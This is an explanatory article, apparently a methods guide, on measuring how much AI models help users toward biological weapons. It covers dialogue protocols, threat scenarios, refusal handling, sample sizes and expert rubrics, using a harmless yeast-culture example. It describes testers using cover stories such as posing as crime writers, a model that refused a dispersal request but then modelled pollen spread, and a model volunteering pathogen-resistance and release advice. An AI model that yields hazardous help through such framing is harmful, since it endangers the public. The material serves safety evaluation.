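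Brent and McKelvey then held dialogues with three 2024 models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They chose the recovery of live poliovirus from commercially obtained synthetic DNA as a test case that would apply to other viruses too. Using the elements of success to judge the models' guidance, they found that all three could accurately guide a user through the task. The abstract reports this finding for the three models together and gives no scores for comparing them.

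*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* concludes that models available in 2024 could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. It adds that this guidance can generalise beyond the paper's one example, and that users can obtain it with plausible cover stories about legitimate research.

Brent and McKelvey, whose study used conversations, propose a new set of benchmarks based on the structure of the task, which would test whether a model can guide a user through each element of success. Conversations can reveal kinds of help that nobody had thought to test, and a fixed set of test items based on them would let a tester check every later model for the same kinds. Brent and McKelvey suggest that the benchmarks could also guide supervised fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) to make a model safer before release. A developer that did this would need to keep some test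 items out of the training.

The preprint says it may already be too late to put better benchmarks into practice, whereas the RAND version says they might help, but that avoiding catastrophe may still take broader interventions.

### From accurate guidance to a successful project

Brent and McKelvey's dialogues are good evidence that the three models could produce accurate guidance on a demanding task. The researchers also infer what a user could do with that guidance, but their study doesn't test that inference.

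Brent, who held the conversations, is a molecular biologist. An expert knows which question to ask next, which answer looks wrong and when a reply has left something out, so some of the competence in the transcripts may be Brent's own. The result could also be biased in the other direction, because a novice might ask naive questions that prompt the model to explain things an expert would never need explained.

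The study also lacks a comparison with people using only the internet, and earlier research suggests that such a comparison matters. Peppin and colleagues describe a 2023 exercise by Soice and colleagues in which three small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to explore how someone might cause a pandemic. Soice and colleagues concluded that the models would make dangerous agents widely accessible, but no group worked without a model. RAND later ran a study with 45 participants, randomly assigning groups to use the internet either alone or with a model. The groups with a model did not produce significantly better plans. OpenAI found no statistically significant uplift among 100 participants, half of whom had doctorates in biology.

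The models may still have helped despite these null results. In a trial with 50 people in each group, the observed difference has to reach about 0.4 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level, so the trial could easily miss a moderate benefit. The models were also much weaker than current ones. The studies do show that an impressive result without a comparison group can shrink considerably once one is added.

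The Norwegian case makes the missing comparison a bigger problem, because the man succeeded with what he found on the internet, years before chatbots could help. If his case shows that written guidance is enough, it also shows that someone could get enough of it without a model. Brent and McKelvey can reply that a model makes the same guidance much easier to obtain and adapt. Jasper Götting of SecureBio makes a similar point in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, where he says that someone with a model can type a question and get all the information synthesised, while someone without one would probably fail to find the pieces. This is plausible, but it is a claim about the difference between people who use a model and people who don't, and a transcript covers only the first group.

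Finally, no one tested the advice in a laboratory. A reader can miss a mistake in a protocol that would be obvious at the bench, or object to a step that would have worked. Brent and McKelvey could hardly have tried the task with untrained volunteers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that testing is often illegal or otherwise off limits because such weapons are so dangerous, and that much of the key evidence is confidential. Testing a harmless substitute can partly fill this gap. Ben Mueller of SecureBio, writing in the same post as Donoughe, reports that a liquid-handling robot followed an AI-written protocol and assembled DNA, which sequencing confirmed. This validated the written protocol in a real laboratory, but with a robot rather than a novice carrying it out.

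### The dispute over tacit knowledge

People disagree about tacit knowledge partly because they define it differently. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, Brent and McKelvey define it so that a trick of the trade stops being tacit as soon as someone writes it down. They divide tacit knowledge into separate capabilities and argue that a model may be able to put guidance on each into words.

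Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, objects in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that this kind of definition is too narrow. She accepts that scientists can make some tacit knowledge explicit, but says that much of it can't be written down so easily. A person may perform an essential movement without being aware of it, and a colleague may learn it only by working alongside them for a long time. Other knowledge is spread across a team, so no single member has all of it.

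Her strongest evidence comes from the Soviet weapons programme. A Russian institute that had designed an anthrax weapon sent extensive protocols and samples to a production site at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the staff there took five years to produce it. They could fill the gaps in their knowledge only when a team of the original scientists came to work alongside them, and adapting the protocol to the site took another three years of experiments and testing. The staff were trained and had state backing, so the case is strong evidence that good instructions are not enough.

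It is less clearly a problem for the argument for testing models in conversation, because a written protocol can't answer questions. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* considers a list of instructions unlikely to be enough to produce a usable weapon, but raises the question of what more interactive teaching might change. Some of what the visiting scientists contributed, such as how to adjust for different equipment, is advice a model could give over many turns. But the visitors could also watch the staff at work, while a model in a text conversation has only what the user thinks to tell it.

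This limitation affects how many errors a conversation can repair. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, gives the example of pipetting, a routine way of transferring small amounts of liquid. A protocol may say to pipette gently, but how gently depends on the sample, the volume and the instrument, and some students need more than 50 attempts to get it right. A novice may damage a sample without knowing why, and so have nothing useful to report to the model. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that AI-generated protocols and troubleshooting advice can contain critical errors that a non-expert cannot spot. Both points suggest that the repair rate will be lowest for the users whom a developer's lower capability threshold is meant to cover.

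Peppin and colleagues reviewed the research available in 2024 and found that it did not support the idea that access to information through the language models of the time could significantly increase biological risk. Someone with good information still needs materials, equipment, laboratory skills and a way to disperse the result, and they cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. They recommend studying every step from getting information to dispersal, instead of the model's biological knowledge alone. They limited their conclusion to the models they reviewed, and it would be a mistake to apply it unchanged to the models of 2026.

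Those who think the barrier is lower than this have evidence beyond the Norwegian case. Donoughe reports that when SecureBio examined the question closely, scientists tended to overestimate their own abilities, how far they agreed with one another on supposedly uncontroversial topics, and how hard it would be to write down what they know. He infers that expert tacit knowledge matters less than many people think, though he says that how much of it can't be put into words is an open empirical question. His post gives no figures, so readers can't judge the size of these effects. It also deals mainly with the intellectual side of a scientist's expertise, so it is a better answer to claims about expert intuition than to claims about manual skills such as pipetting.

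Li and colleagues, who built the WMDP question set, expect the other barriers to change too. Laboratory automation and outsourcing may reduce the manual work a project requires, and some kinds of knowledge help people get past obstacles to acquiring equipment and materials. Olvera partly agrees. She expects automated laboratories to take over more of the work that now depends on manual skill, but says that today's systems are built for particular workflows and that experts must calibrate each new workflow.

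Practitioners also disagree about how demanding the manual work is. A reader who claims experience with DNA commented that Olvera's essay slightly exaggerates, because most solutions don't need perfect technique and introductory chemistry courses teach students to recognise common measurement problems. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but Olvera chose the essay's examples to show how difficult the work can be.

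The cases of the Soviet factory and the Norwegian bomb-maker don't settle how high the barrier is for someone with a current model. The factory was trying to reproduce a weapon at scale, and its staff had no chatbot to consult. The bomb-maker is one success out of an unknown number of attempts, and he worked in chemistry. Olvera points out that a trace of contamination usually matters little in chemistry, but in biology it can multiply and take over a culture. The two cases do make extreme positions hard to hold, because trained people with detailed instructions can clearly fail for lack of skill, and at least one untrained person has acquired enough skill by reading, trying and failing.

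The two sides disagree mainly about how much a novice can learn by failing and then asking for help. Researchers can study that with harmless laboratory work. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) also say that skill is often the main barrier for untrained people, and they caution that such studies are difficult to do well. The randomised trial of novices with mid-2025 models is more direct evidence on this point than any of the historical cases. A text-based dialogue can show whether the model asks about the right symptoms and revises its advice sensibly, but a developer that counts on manual skill as the remaining barrier needs laboratory evidence for that part of its argument.

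### The transcripts shown to the New York Times

In April 2026 the New York Times reported on more than a dozen chatbot conversations that scientists had shared with it. According to Gabriel Dance's article, which The Star reprinted as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), even publicly available models had described how to obtain genetic material, turn it into weapons and use them.

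The clearest example of a model going beyond its user's questions comes from David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company hired to test a model before release. The model described how to make a pathogen resist treatment and how to release it. Relman has advised the federal government on biological threats, yet he said the model "was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it." A fixed question set would probably have missed this advice, because even a rubric for written answers gives credit only for what its writer foresaw. Relman didn't name the model, citing a confidentiality agreement. He said the company added some safeguards afterwards, but he considered them insufficient.

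Many of the other conversations came from Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. He sometimes posed as a crime writer or an ethicist, and often simply as a scientist. In one exchange, ChatGPT declined to help model the spread of biological material because the information would be too easy to misuse, but then modelled the spread of pollen over a city. SecureBio found the same pattern of refusing and then helping in GPT-5.5.

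The companies replied that the conversations lacked enough detail for someone to cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic distinguished between "plausible-sounding text" and what a person would need to act. OpenAI said the example about dispersal did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". Google said its own biologists had judged Esvelt's Gemini chats, which came from an earlier model, to be harmless and based on public information. It also said its newest models would no longer answer the more serious requests.

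The Times showed the transcripts to seven outside experts. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical details could help skilled biologists refine a plan, because experienced actors often have more trouble turning a virus into a weapon than making it. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai, doubted that an amateur could make a virus and compared the task to reassembling a Swiss watch, but he was concerned about experienced people using AI.

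Kuhn and Palacios were thus worried about people who already have laboratory skills, whereas most of the argument over tacit knowledge is about novices. A skilled person may lack only a plan, and a conversation can supply one. Transformer reports that most biorisk evaluations test how well a model can guide someone through designing and producing a pathogen, and Götting describes the operational side of weapons development as less well understood. Evaluators can use open-ended conversations to explore that side before anyone has written a question set.

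A transcript can prove that a particular model produced a particular answer, but not that the answer was correct. One scientist who obtained 8,000 words of instructions from Google's Deep Research said they were not entirely accurate but could still significantly help someone with malicious intent. Outsiders can't check that judgment, because publishing the transcript would spread the information it contains. They also can't tell from the companies' replies how Google's biologists reached their own judgment.

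A transcript doesn't show how often a model gives dangerous answers. A tester who holds several hundred conversations will probably see one even if the model gives them only 1% of the time, and will show that one to a journalist. A low rate is only partly reassuring, since a malicious user can keep trying too. Still, a developer needs to know the rate to tell whether a new safeguard has reduced it. To measure it, the tester would have to record the failed attempts as well as the successful ones, along with the exact model version and the safeguards in force, and repeat the important requests several times. To find out what the model added, someone with similar knowledge would have to attempt the same task with a search engine instead of the model.

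## Planning and running the dialogues

A tester has to settle the protocol before the first dialogue, because two models cannot be compared if each talks to a different user about a different problem. Most of the choices trade freedom against comparability. Two specialists who may ask anything will probably discover more than they would by following a script, but their conversations will differ, so a gap between their results may come from the specialists instead of the models.

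### The threat scenario

A threat scenario describes who the user is, what they want to do and what they have to work with. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to name the type of actor, the kind of misuse and the capability that would enable it. In their invented example, a small group has about $15,000 and no member with more than an undergraduate science degree, and its main obstacle is specialised laboratory technique. In a dialogue based on this example, the user shouldn't use a graduate student's vocabulary or own equipment the group couldn't afford, and most of the questions should be about technique.

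Researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights fixed much more than this in a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). They gave everyone within a domain the same goal, the same budget and a one-page profile of the person they were to play. Each participant then wrote a plan covering a set list of stages, so graders could compare plans stage by stage. However, a result for one goal may not hold for another, and because the researchers chose the goal, the study couldn't measure how much a model helps someone choose one.

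The scenario should also specify how far the user has got. Some of Gupta and colleagues' participants planned with the model from the start, while others wrote a plan with only a search engine and revised it with the model on a second day. In at least one domain, the two comparisons showed statistically significant changes in opposite directions. A model might likewise be good at telling a student how to set up a pH meter but bad at correcting a procedure she has already written, so a tester who tried only one of these could draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

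### Who plays the user

A specialist can learn a lot from a few hours of dialogue because they can challenge the model's wrong answers immediately. Specialist dialogues are useful for finding the best help a model can give or testing the higher capability threshold, but they provide little evidence of what help a novice would get.

Novices give more direct evidence about the lower threshold, but recruiting them is slow. Gupta and colleagues set a maximum level of training for each domain and a minimum for all but the nuclear domain. In biology, for example, participants needed at least one college-level course in a relevant subject but couldn't have finished a degree in the field. The researchers reasoned that people with no training couldn't act on the guidance, and that people with too much might not need it. They invited over 7,000 people, of whom more than 2,000 registered, and ended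 up with 527 usable participants. They also tried to balance the groups by earlier experience with language models. This is worth copying because a practised user will probably get more out of the same model.

Smaller trials are cheaper but may show very little. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which novices had five hours to write a plan using only their assigned model, either Beam or a rival, Kimi K3. Aliases hid which model was which, so participants' expectations couldn't favour either. Citing the small sample and an outlier, the report concludes only that neither model offers novices material uplift. But a small sample and an outlier make the result less certain, and they can't show that uplift is absent. Comparing two models also can't show how much either one helps beyond what a search engine provides.

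The third option is to have a language model play the user, because real users are costly and make comparisons hard to repeat (*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, 2026). A simulated user can hold a thousand conversations overnight, but those conversations may not be much like real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 ordinary tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, and raised the models' success rates above what they achieved with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users made models look better than they were on moderately difficult retail tasks and worse on hard ones.

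If the same held for laboratory advice, a tester using simulated users would underestimate models on the hard tasks that matter most for ruling out a danger. We don't know whether it does, because customers returning shoes have little in common with novices at a lab bench. Simulated users also tend to disclose information too early, which is probably a worse problem in biology than in retail because a language model playing a novice has been trained on a lot of biology. It may mention the age of the calibration solution before anyone asks, when a real student wouldn't have thought it relevant.

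Testers can give the simulated user a short list of facts and tell it to reveal each one only when asked. They can also have people repeat a sample of the dialogues as a check. General quality checks on simulators may not be enough. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* reports that three existing sets of checks all failed to detect when a simulated user gave one model more favourable feedback, even though this changed the models' scores and rankings.

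### How much of the script to fix

| Script | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | Can reveal help that nobody thought to test | Results depend heavily on the tester |
| Fixed opening, with rules for follow-ups | Every model starts from the same point, and users can still report what happened | Testers need training, and conversations still diverge |
| Fixed prompts throughout | Easy to repeat on every model | No one can correct an error or answer the model's questions |

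Evaluators can keep prompts fixed and still imitate users of different ability by writing several versions of each prompt. Lee and colleagues did this for RAND in the second part of their study of biological software. They asked seven models to operate two design programs, and wrote prompts in three or four tiers, each adding information to the one before, which were meant to represent users with increasing knowledge. In the harmless version of one task, the model had to redesign green fluorescent protein, which biologists use as a glowing marker. The lowest tier gave the protein's name and how different the new one had to be. The highest tier listed every position in the protein that the model should not change. Each model had ten attempts at each tier, each in a fresh session.

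More biological detail did not reliably improve the results. It helped with the fluorescent protein, largely because the upper tiers stated how long the new protein should be, and models had often got the length wrong. On a more complicated protein, models did worse with more detailed prompts. Lee and colleagues speculate that the extra detail steered the models towards one data file and away from a database they also needed. With the other program, more detail had no consistent effect, because it mostly explained how the program's scores work, while many of the failures were errors in calculation or data handling.

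These comparisons are rough because refusals and developers' content filters removed some of the strongest models from several of them, and because ten attempts give a very imprecise success rate. Seven successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat a longer prompt as a stand-in for a more expert user. An expert would look at the failed output and supply the missing detail, which a prompt written in advance cannot do.

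Lee and colleagues think that a person asking follow-up questions could have prevented many of the failures they saw, even without knowing the software. Grok 4.3 often abandoned the protein design program when it found that the computer had no graphics processor, although according to the instructions the program could run without one. A user could probably have corrected this in one sentence. For most measurements, a fixed opening with rules for follow-ups seems the best compromise. The tester can write one opening for each level of knowledge, then let the user report results and ask for help.

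### Leading questions

A tester who knows the answer can easily give it away. Asking "Could the calibration solution be stale?" supplies the diagnosis, and a model that merely agrees will get credit for finding it. The tester could instead ask "I soaked the electrode for an hour and it still drifts. What now?", which includes only what a student would have seen. Testers can also help in less obvious ways. A specialist who asks "are you sure?" only after wrong answers reveals which answers are wrong, and one who pursues the best of five suggestions has made the choice for the model.

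Kevin Esvelt, the genetic engineer whose chats the New York Times later reported on, ran a small study in which this problem is central. He was an author of a forthcoming report on a danger that was not yet public and that the models had no information about. *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025) describes how he used the months before the report came out to test whether a model could help someone work out what the danger was.

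Twelve people with graduate training in biology, none of whom knew of the report, had an hour to answer three questions. Ten used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and web search, and two used web search alone. Esvelt then asked Sonnet and a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same questions, while trying not to mention anything that would earn points on the rubric. After 15 minutes he submitted each model's summary of the conversation.

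| Who asked | What they used | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten biologists | Sonnet and web search | 28.5 (mean) |
| Two biologists | Web search | 43.5 (mean) |
| Esvelt | Sonnet | 80.2 |
| Esvelt | Haiku | 5 |

The most relevant public article, marked the same way, scored 36. Esvelt proposes that models pass through four stages. At the first, a model can't reason correctly about a threat even when an expert who knows of it asks the questions. At the second, it can do so only for such an expert. At the third, it can do so for experts who don't know of the threat, and at the fourth, for anyone. He places Haiku at the first stage and Sonnet at the second. If models do pass through these stages, a developer could use experts who know of an unpublished danger to get early warning of what later models will tell everyone else. Esvelt cautions that a new model might skip a stage and that this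 one danger may not be typical.

Two people are far too few to compare Sonnet with web search. The gap between 28.5 and 80.2 is more interesting, but Esvelt's knowledge of the answer is only one possible cause. He may also have scored higher because he asked for examples and a reappraisal whether the model was right or wrong, whereas the biologists largely accepted its first, mistaken claims. A third possible cause is that the biologists submitted their own responses, while Esvelt submitted a summary written by Sonnet. Sonnet also marked the answers and may have been biased towards its own text.

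Haiku's score of 5 is some evidence that Esvelt's questions didn't contain the answer, because even a weaker model could probably have repeated it. But Esvelt says that he can't be confident he gave both models equal help, and that his ability to avoid irrelevant tangents almost certainly raised his score with Sonnet. Testing biologists who didn't know the answer, but had learned to ask for examples and reappraisals as he did, would have helped to separate these explanations. If they had scored about 80, Sonnet would belong at the third stage.

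To avoid leading the model, the tester can work from a card listing what the user knows and has observed, and use the same short list of neutral follow-ups after right and wrong answers. A second specialist can then go through the transcript and note where each rubric item first appears. The model gets no credit for items the tester mentioned first. For example, if a transcript covers eight of ten items but the tester introduced three of those eight, the model gets credit for five of the remaining seven, and its score is 71% instead of 80%.

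It also helps to show the tester's messages, without the model's replies, to someone who doesn't know the answer. If that person can work out the answer from the questions, the questions were leading. These rules limit specialists' freedom to follow a hunch, which is part of what makes them valuable. A team with enough time can first hold free conversations to find out what is worth measuring, then run a second round under the rules.

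### Turns and tools

A turn limit treats every model alike, but it penalises a model that sensibly begins with two questions about the user's equipment. A time limit is closer to how people work, but it favours fast models and fast typists. Under either limit, testers can record the turn at which each problem was solved, so that someone who stopped at five turns can compare results with someone who allowed twenty.

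One long dialogue per problem may not be realistic. Gupta and colleagues' participants wrote about 350 plans with the model's help over 6,829 conversations, or roughly 19 per plan, with an average of about four prompts and responses in each. They were filling in a form that took them through the plan stage by stage, which may have encouraged short exchanges. Still, it is normal for users to start afresh, and doing so can help when the model has settled on a mistake. A protocol could allow this and count all the conversations about one problem as a single attempt.

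The model should have the tools that the user in the scenario would have, which today usually include web search. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that browsing substantially improved results on biological risk tests in OpenAI's earlier work, so a dialogue without it could understate the help available. But a model with a browser may find the answer key, and because the web changes, a test repeated six months later is not quite the same. To keep the model from finding the answers on one test, Wallace and colleagues blocked certain sources, including an online library of laboratory protocols.

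A model may not use a tool it is given. When Wallace and colleagues gave a browser to a model they had trained on hacking challenges, it didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts. Models may also have different search tools. In part of RAND's study, some used their developers' own search systems and others used Google's, but Lee and colleagues judged that this made very little difference because the files they supplied already contained what the models needed.

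### Refusals

A dialogue protocol needs a rule for refusals, because how testers handle them can completely change the result. RAND's test ended an attempt at the first refusal or filter block, even if the model had already done part of the work. Testers can also count a refused answer as a failure, treat it as missing, or ask the developer for a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, are an extreme case of refusals lowering a score. Wallace and colleagues tested them on Gryphon Free Response, a set of long-form questions about biological threats. An autograder marks the answers against detailed rubrics. Human experts score about 20%. The released models scored about 0% because they always refused.

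If refusals count as failures, gpt-oss did far worse than the experts, which might be misread as showing that it knows nothing about the subject. If they count as missing, no answers are left to score. OpenAI also trained a version that didn't refuse and gave it further training in biology, and that version did better than the experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute their gains on biology tests partly to the end of the refusals and partly to greater capability. Because anyone can download and alter the model, the altered version's result is the most relevant to risk.

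In a dialogue, one refusal can remove many answers. Suppose a tester plans ten dialogues of ten answers each, and the model ends three of them by refusing at the third turn. That leaves 76 answers. If 57 are right, the score is 57% if the tester counts the lost answers as failures and 75% if the tester leaves them out. The 75% is biased because all the lost answers come from the later steps, which may well be the hardest and most hazardous.

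A version that doesn't refuse avoids this problem, but normally only the developer can supply one, and it may be weaker than the released model in other ways. McCaslin and colleagues note that models with safeguards sometimes score higher than those without, which suggests that training a model to be more compliant can harm its performance. A tester can check by giving both versions harmless problems of similar difficulty, such as the pH meter problem. If the version that doesn't refuse does worse on these, its score on the hazardous questions is probably too low as well.

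The safest course is to test both versions, count the released version's refusals as failures, and report how many refusals came from the model and how many from any outside filter.

### Repeats and sample size

Answers within a dialogue resemble one another because errors tend to cluster, so ten answers from one dialogue carry less information than ten answers from ten dialogues. If *N* is the total number of graded answers, *m* the number in each dialogue and *ρ* the correlation between answers in the same dialogue, the equivalent number of independent answers is

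*N*ₑ = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

For 100 answers, with ten per dialogue and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 100/5.5, or about 18. At a score of 50%, the margin of error is about 23 percentage points, compared with 10 for 100 independent answers. The table shows what happens when the tester spreads the same 100 answers over more dialogues.

| Dialogues | Answers in each | Equivalent if *ρ* = 0.1 | Equivalent if *ρ* = 0.5 |
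|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 53 | 18 |
| 20 | 5 | 71 | 33 |
| 50 | 2 | 91 | 67 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

Making the dialogues longer hardly helps. If answers within a dialogue have a correlation of 0.5, ten dialogues of any length give at most as much information as 20 independent answers. A tester who wants the equivalent of 100 needs 55 dialogues of ten answers each. Short dialogues are statistically more efficient, but they leave out the later turns, where users report what went wrong and models correct themselves. Those turns are the main reason for holding a dialogue. Testers have to estimate the correlation in a pilot, since it will vary with the task and the model.

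Another option is to give each dialogue a single result, such as whether the student got the meter working, so that ten dialogues count as ten results rather than 100.

Repeating the same opening many times shows how much a model's responses to it vary, but adds little about other problems. Lee and colleagues followed this logic when they tested whether models could choose suitable software. They asked each question three times but based their error bars on the number of questions. A tester can also save a transcript up to a critical turn and have the model continue from there twenty times, to estimate how often it makes a particular mistake without rerunning the earlier turns. Other models can continue from the same point, though the transcript will then attribute to them advice that they didn't give.

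Dialogues with the same tester also resemble one another. If three specialists hold all the dialogues, as in SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5, even hundreds of dialogues reflect only three people's ways of asking. In a comparison of two models, each specialist should talk to both, in random order and without knowing which is which, so that differences between specialists largely cancel out. Specialists will learn something from the first conversation, but the random order keeps that from favouring either model.

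### What to record

McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report the model version, the active safeguards, their elicitation methods, and the number of runs. Developers should also say whether they tested the released version and, if not, how much the two versions differ in capability. A dialogue needs a fuller record, including every message with its time, every search and its results, any departure from the script, and the reason the conversation ended. Without the search results, nobody can tell whether the model knew the answer or had just read it. The record should also include abandoned dialogues, as it would any other failed attempt.

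Much of this material is too sensitive to publish. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave the sensitive details out of the public report and give them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, which would contribute a statement to the report.

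## Writing a rubric and grading with experts

After a dialogue ends, someone has to judge whether the model's advice would have worked. Open-answer questions need the same judgment, so most of the methods below apply to both.

### Why the answers are hard to grade

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Early insights from developing question answer evaluations for frontier AI*, open-ended questions give a much more complete picture of a model than multiple-choice ones, but they are hard to write and to grade automatically. Many different answers can be valid. Yeast can grow in laboratory broth, malt extract or diluted grape juice, for example, but a grader who expects broth may mark the other two wrong. On a DNA design task in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam often proposed strategies that the rubric didn't recognise, and it got little or no credit for them. The strategies may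 well have been bad, but the scores don't show that, because nobody made the DNA.

A fluent answer can also contain one fatal error. Suppose a model explains everything about growing yeast correctly, except that it has the student add the yeast to broth straight off the boil, which would kill the yeast. The error takes up half a sentence and sounds as confident as the rest. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, had specialists rate 942 answers from one model on five scales, including accuracy and how likely an ordinary user would be to accept the answer instead of trying again or looking elsewhere. An answer that rates low on accuracy and high on acceptance is plausible but wrong, and users are least likely to repair this kind of error in conversation.

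Few people can grade such answers, and a doctorate may not be enough. On the UK AI Security Institute's own open-ended questions, people with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Specialists can often recognise a right answer that they couldn't have produced, but they need a good rubric to grade questions they would have got wrong. Grading also requires knowledge from several professions. Ackerman and colleagues' 15 graders included microbiologists, biodefence specialists and people who knew how terrorists and states run covert operations.

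Careful grading is slow. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report that expert annotators for *SciHazard*, their benchmark of hazardous science questions, needed an average of 1.47 hours per answer, plus 0.62 hours for each round of review. Ackerman and colleagues gave each grader 200 to 400 answers. At the *SciHazard* pace, 300 answers would take one person 11 working weeks before any review, so Ackerman's graders probably worked much faster and may have checked less.

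A grader who is unsure about the yeast advice can try it and look at the flask the next morning. Advice on a hazardous task usually can't be tested, so the grader has to judge it by reading it. Outsiders can't easily correct that judgment, because the answers and the rubric are usually secret. A mistake in the rubric may therefore last for years, whereas thousands of candidates have a reason to find a mistake in an ordinary exam's answer key.

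### Building a rubric for a yeast culture

Suppose the question is how to grow an overnight liquid culture of baker's yeast from a packet of dried yeast. The rubric's writer should first define success, for example as a flask that is visibly cloudier the next morning than an identical flask without yeast. Two people who have grown such cultures can then separately list what has to happen for it to succeed. Differences between their lists are useful because they often reveal a valid alternative method or a step that one person does without thinking.

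Each item should describe what a step achieves rather than one way of doing it. For example, an answer can meet "Kills microbes in the broth and flask" with either a pressure cooker or a laboratory steriliser. Items should also specify the order of steps where order matters. If the item is only "Cools the broth", an answer that cools it after adding the yeast will get the point. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) name the sequence of steps and clarity as problems they still had to solve in designing rubrics for laboratory protocols.

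| Item | Weight | Required |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Uses a broth with sugar and a source of nitrogen | 3 | Yes |
| 2. Kills microbes in the broth and flask | 3 | No |
| 3. Cools the broth to about 30°C before adding yeast | 3 | Yes |
| 4. Wets the dried yeast in warm water first | 1 | No |
| 5. Gives a suitable amount of yeast | 1 | No |
| 6. Covers the flask loosely so that gas can escape | 3 | Yes |
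| 7. Keeps the culture at about 30°C | 2 | No |
| 8. Shakes or stirs the culture | 1 | No |
| 9. Says how long to wait | 1 | No |
| 10. Compares the flask with one that has no yeast | 2 | No |

The rubric also needs a rule for wrong statements, because otherwise a model can earn points by listing every possibility, including contradictory temperatures. The rubrics for World-Class Biology, a SecureBio question set used in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, list relevant scientific errors as well as required content.

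Dialogues also need a rule for advice that the model later corrects. If the model recommends hot broth in its third message and corrects this in its fourth, before the student has done anything, the grader can reasonably give the point. If the correction comes after the student has killed the yeast, she has lost a packet and a day. That loss hardly matters with yeast, but a similar mistake with a scarce material could end a project. The grader should therefore mark what the student would have done at each stage, not just the final version of the advice.

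Before using the rubric, its writer should try it on some good answers, some bad ones and some good ones with a single planted error. Li and colleagues used planted errors to test automated graders for SciHazard, changing critical values in answers to 200 questions so that the procedures would no longer work. The scores from their own checklist-based method fell by 27% on average, but scores hardly changed when the same language model made a single overall judgment. Human graders can take the same test, and a grader who misses the planted error needs either a clearer rubric or more training.

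### Points, weights and required steps

Let *x*ᵢ be 1 if an answer satisfies item *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and let *w*ᵢ be the item's weight. There are three common ways to turn the items into a result:

- additive points: the number of satisfied items divided by the number of items, or Σ*x*ᵢ / *n*
- weighted points: Σ*w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ / Σ*w*ᵢ
- required steps: the answer passes only if *x*ᵢ = 1 for every required item

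Suppose the answer that adds yeast to boiling broth also leaves out the comparison flask. It scores 80% with additive points because it satisfies eight of the ten items, and 75% with weighted points because it loses 5 of 20. It fails under required steps, and a student who followed it would fail too.

Heavier weights don't solve the problem, because a weight can reflect how much a step helps but not that the project fails without it. To bring this answer below 50%, the weight for cooling the broth would have to be more than 13, over four times that of any other item. An answer that got only the cooling step right would then score over 40%.

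Required steps have a drawback too, because an answer that misses one fails whether it is nearly perfect or hopeless. The results also depend heavily on the rubric writer's judgment of what is essential. Yeast grows without shaking, for example, but if an expert wrongly marks shaking as required, every answer that leaves the flask unshaken will fail. A sensible compromise is to check the required steps first and use points only to compare the answers that pass.

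The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a scale of this kind for laboratory protocols written by models. Pairs of grading models score each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means that the protocol is infeasible because at least one essential component is missing. The institute has tried selected protocols in a laboratory to validate the scores. It first saw models write feasible protocols in late 2024. The method comes from *Long-Form Tasks* by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, who wanted to measure how helpful models are as scientific assistants.

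Protocols that score 5 or more count as feasible, so the share of protocols reaching that score summarizes feasibility better than the mean does. For example, a pair of protocols scoring 9 and 1 has the same mean as a pair that both score 5, but only one protocol in the first pair is feasible.

### Varied scenarios and gradable answers

The tester's choice of scenario determines how precise the rubric can be. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compared early planning studies by RAND and OpenAI. The two studies made opposite choices of scenario, and neither found significant uplift.

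RAND had 15 groups of three people each plan towards one of four harmful outcomes, and let each group decide how to reach it. The results could apply to a wide range of plans, but RAND needed many experts and an elaborate procedure to assess them. OpenAI instead gave all 100 participants the same scenario and asked them to find specific steps. One or two people could then grade every answer, but there is little reason to think one scenario represents all the others.

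OpenAI also made the score depend on order. Walsh explains that if a participant missed an early step, the later ones earned nothing even if they were right. Suppose a plan has ten steps and a participant finds each one with a probability of 80%, independently of the rest. Under additive points the expected score is 80%. If credit stops at the first missing step, the expected score is

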